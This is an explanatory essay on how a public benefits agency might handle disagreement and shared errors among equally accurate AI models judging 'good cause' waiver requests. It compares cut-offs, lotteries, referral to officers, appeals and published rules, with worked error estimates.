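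Equally accurate models may not differ much in practice. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) used partly synthetic hospital records to simulate a care programme with 250 places for 1,000 patients, about 320 of whom qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. The researchers used four methods to produce sets of roughly 1,000 or more models with nearly equal accuracy. Two models from the same set typically agreed on about 95% of patients. Depending on the method, 15–30% of qualified patients got no place from any model in the set.

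Part of that exclusion comes from the shortage of places. A typical single model left out about 32% of the qualified patients. Having hundreds of alternative models helped some of them, but the worst method of producing those alternatives helped almost nobody. Easy ways of producing variety worked badly. Shuffling the order of the training data, for example, gave about 960 models but only 75 different selections of patients.

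### Blind spots that extra models share

Some shared mistakes come from the training data, and adding more models trained on the same data won't reliably remove them. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove this in *Monoculture Robust Learning* for models that sort cases into two classes with known right answers. They study the chance that every model in a group is wrong about the same person.

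Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from someone whose violent partner hides the post, and the agency trains its models on 10,000 past files. The chance that none of those files contains such a story is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If none of the agency's past files includes an applicant with a violent partner, all the models may refuse such applicants, whether the agency trains three models or 300. With 50,000 past files, the chance that none does falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues show that for some simple problems, every accurate training method needs an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of a shared failure to γ. This requirement is a worst case. A language model may have learned about violent partners from its general training text, even if the agency's files include no such applicant.

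Extra models help more when a mistake comes from random choices during training, such as the network's starting weights. Let *q*, which must be below one half, be the chance that one model is wrong about a given person. Suppose also that training on two separate datasets with the same random choices gives different answers about that person with probability at most ρ. If the agency then trains *k* models on one dataset, with fresh random choices each time, the chance that all of them are wrong is at most:

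(2*q* + √ρ)^*k*

This limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets the agency might have drawn. With *q* = 10%, ρ = 1% and five models, the limit is about 0.24% for at least 90% of datasets. The method works because the mistake then depends mainly on the random choices, which the agency can make again. But training methods this stable need a lot of data. Training each model on a separate batch is usually more efficient. If two models are trained on separate batches and each has a 10% chance of being wrong about someone, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%.

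An agency that adapts one company's language model several times also risks having every version make the same mistake, because they share a base. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of making every version built on it misjudge an excuse, and that otherwise none does. Three versions of one base would then all misjudge it 10% of the time, while three versions with separately trained bases would all misjudge it 0.1% of the time.

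Even when these methods succeed, they only make it likely that at least one model is right. That is enough for an applicant who can try several offices, but a single agency still has to decide which model to follow when they disagree.

### Sending files to people

The agency could ask an officer to decide whenever the models disagree or the probability is close to 50%. Many people seem to want this. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 US adults about eight kinds of decision, from tumour detection to flight upgrades. They described two AI systems that agreed with human experts equally often but sometimes disagreed with each other, then offered participants pairs of ways to settle the disagreements. Participants chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and a random outcome in 27.9%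 of the pairs that included one. They preferred an expert more strongly when more was at stake.

The survey measures what people think is fair, not whether experts decide better. The costs in it were also small, such as $5 on an airline ticket. If an officer can decide 1,000 files a year, the agency needs 100 officers for its 100,000 close files. If they are wrong on a quarter of these, errors fall from 40,000 to 25,000, and somebody has considered each applicant's reasons.

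But none of the 10,000 confident errors reaches an officer. Cohen and colleagues point out that models can consistently agree on a wrong answer, so agreement doesn't show that a file can safely be left to them. The bereaved applicants would be refused without anyone doubting the result.

Referring a case can also amount to refusing it if the decision is delayed. Meyer and colleagues note that researchers who want models to abstain rarely say what happens next. Often nothing happens, and a loan that nobody approves is in effect refused. The agency could avoid this by continuing to pay benefits until an officer decides, though it would then pay some people who turn out not to qualify.

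To find confident errors, the agency has to select some files using something other than the model's uncertainty. One option is a statistical test that flags people who are unlike those in the training data. In the Swiss unemployment records, all of Jain and colleagues' models gave one person a very high risk and another a very low one. Both predictions were wrong, and the test flagged both people. Two examples show that the test can catch confident errors, but not how often it does. At the setting they used, it also flagged about 20% of people, which would be 200,000 of the agency's files. It would probably miss the bereaved applicants, because losing a grandparent is not unusual.

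If officers reread a random 1% of the confident files, they would see 9,000 files, including about 49 of the wrongly refused bereavement requests. Nine officers could do this in a year. They should decide each case before seeing the model's answer, so that they don't defer to it. Someone also has to sort the results by the applicant's reason, or the pattern won't show.

### Appealing to a different decider

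Applicants can also select files for review by appealing. An appeal doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch errors that referral misses. It should go to a decision-maker unlikely to make the same error, which rules out another run of the same model and makes another company's model a doubtful choice. An officer who hears the applicant in person gets new information and also has a different background.

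Most people may never appeal. If 2% of the 4,900 bereaved applicants do, and the officer grants 90 of those 98 appeals, about 4,800 people will still have the wrong answer. To correct their results too, the agency would have to treat her decisions as evidence of a fault, fix the prompt and rerun the other files. If an appeal changes only the appellant's own result, the system mostly helps people who have the time, confidence or legal advice to appeal.

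Appeals also reveal only some of the model's mistakes, since nobody appeals against a waiver they were wrongly granted. An agency that corrected its model only after successful appeals would become steadily more lenient. It would need the random sample to find wrong grants as well as wrong refusals.

### Publishing the model's habits as rules

An agency could instead accept that its model has turned parts of the standard into rules, and make those rules public. Black and colleagues propose something similar for choosing a model. They want developers to write down a "meta-rule", a list of requirements that any acceptable model must meet, with reasons for each. A lender might require that the model be more than 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal rates of correct approval across demographic groups. Developers would then have to justify their choice of model,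 but an applicant couldn't learn from the meta-rule how the model will treat her excuse.

To do that, the agency would have to publish patterns in the model's decisions. In the earlier example, officials tested copies of one woman's file and found that the model excused a late form if she had spent at least three days in hospital, plus three more for each deadline she had missed before. They could publish that pattern as a proposed rule. A charity for people with bowel disease might object that a recurring illness causes repeated lateness, so the model counts the illness against the applicant. If the agency agrees, it can change the rule before adopting it.

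The pattern in the model's decisions existed before anyone published it, so publishing it gives people notice and a chance to object, and requires an official to defend the result. Borderline applicants would know what to submit, and a court could compare the decisions with the published text.

Officials can publish only the patterns they have found, though, and a new model or prompt may change those patterns. As with any rule, dishonest applicants can tailor their applications to the published text, and it will give wrong results in unusual cases. The agency could reduce these errors by letting an officer depart from the rule when an applicant has something new to say, as English law already requires. It could also promise to follow the published text whenever the model is stricter.

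### Three options compared

The table shows three of these methods applied to the million requests, assuming that public comments reveal the fault in bereavement cases and that the agency corrects it.

| Method | Errors | Do identical files get the same result? | Can applicants predict the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 50% | 50,000 | Yes | Rarely, because the patterns are hidden |
| Lottery for close files | 53,300 | No, on about a third of close files | At best they know their odds |
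| Officers decide close files | 35,000 | No, on up to about 38% of close files | Rarely, unless officers publish reasons |
| Published patterns | 45,100 | Yes | Yes, where a published pattern covers them |

The 38% figure is based on officers making independent mistakes, and they would disagree less if they shared training or prejudices. On these figures, officers are about as inconsistent as the lottery, but they make far fewer mistakes on the close files. An officer can also explain a refusal, which gives the applicant reasons to answer on appeal.

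Referral reduces errors on files where the model is unsure, and publication reduces errors on files where it is confident. An agency that did both would make about 30,100 errors. This estimate assumes that officers are more accurate than the model on close files. If they were wrong on 45% of those files, referral would increase errors, so the agency should test officers on close files before hiring a hundred.

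### When more than one answer is acceptable

Where "good cause" permits either result, neither is an error, but a model trained to give one preferred answer doesn't show that the other was permissible. Pluralistic alignment aims to train models that represent a range of defensible judgements. Such a model might estimate that 60% of experienced officers would accept the story about an old address as good cause, and give the best argument on each side.

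The agency would still have to decide how to use this. If it grants a waiver whenever most officers would, all 10,000 applicants with that story get the same answer. If it grants each request with a probability of 60%, chance decides who gets a waiver. Showing an officer both arguments and letting her decide keeps more of the judgement, because she can see that the law leaves her a choice. But an officer would have to review every such file, and her colleagues would sometimes choose differently.

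Someone also has to decide whose judgements belong in the range. Officers, judges, taxpayers and benefit claimants might give very different answers about an old address. Officers know the files best, but if most of them doubt claims of depression, a model that represents them faithfully will reproduce that doubt. Jain and colleagues similarly reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a planned lottery, because social biases often concentrate bad outcomes on marginalised people.

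The agency could remove judgements that the statute doesn't allow, but it would then have to decide which refusals are prejudiced and which are only strict. It could start with decisions upheld on appeal, although these would underrepresent applicants who never appeal. A legislature or an elected body could choose the group and publish its reasons. If the choice is left to the developer, a company will decide which disagreements about illness, grief and carelessness the agency's officers see.
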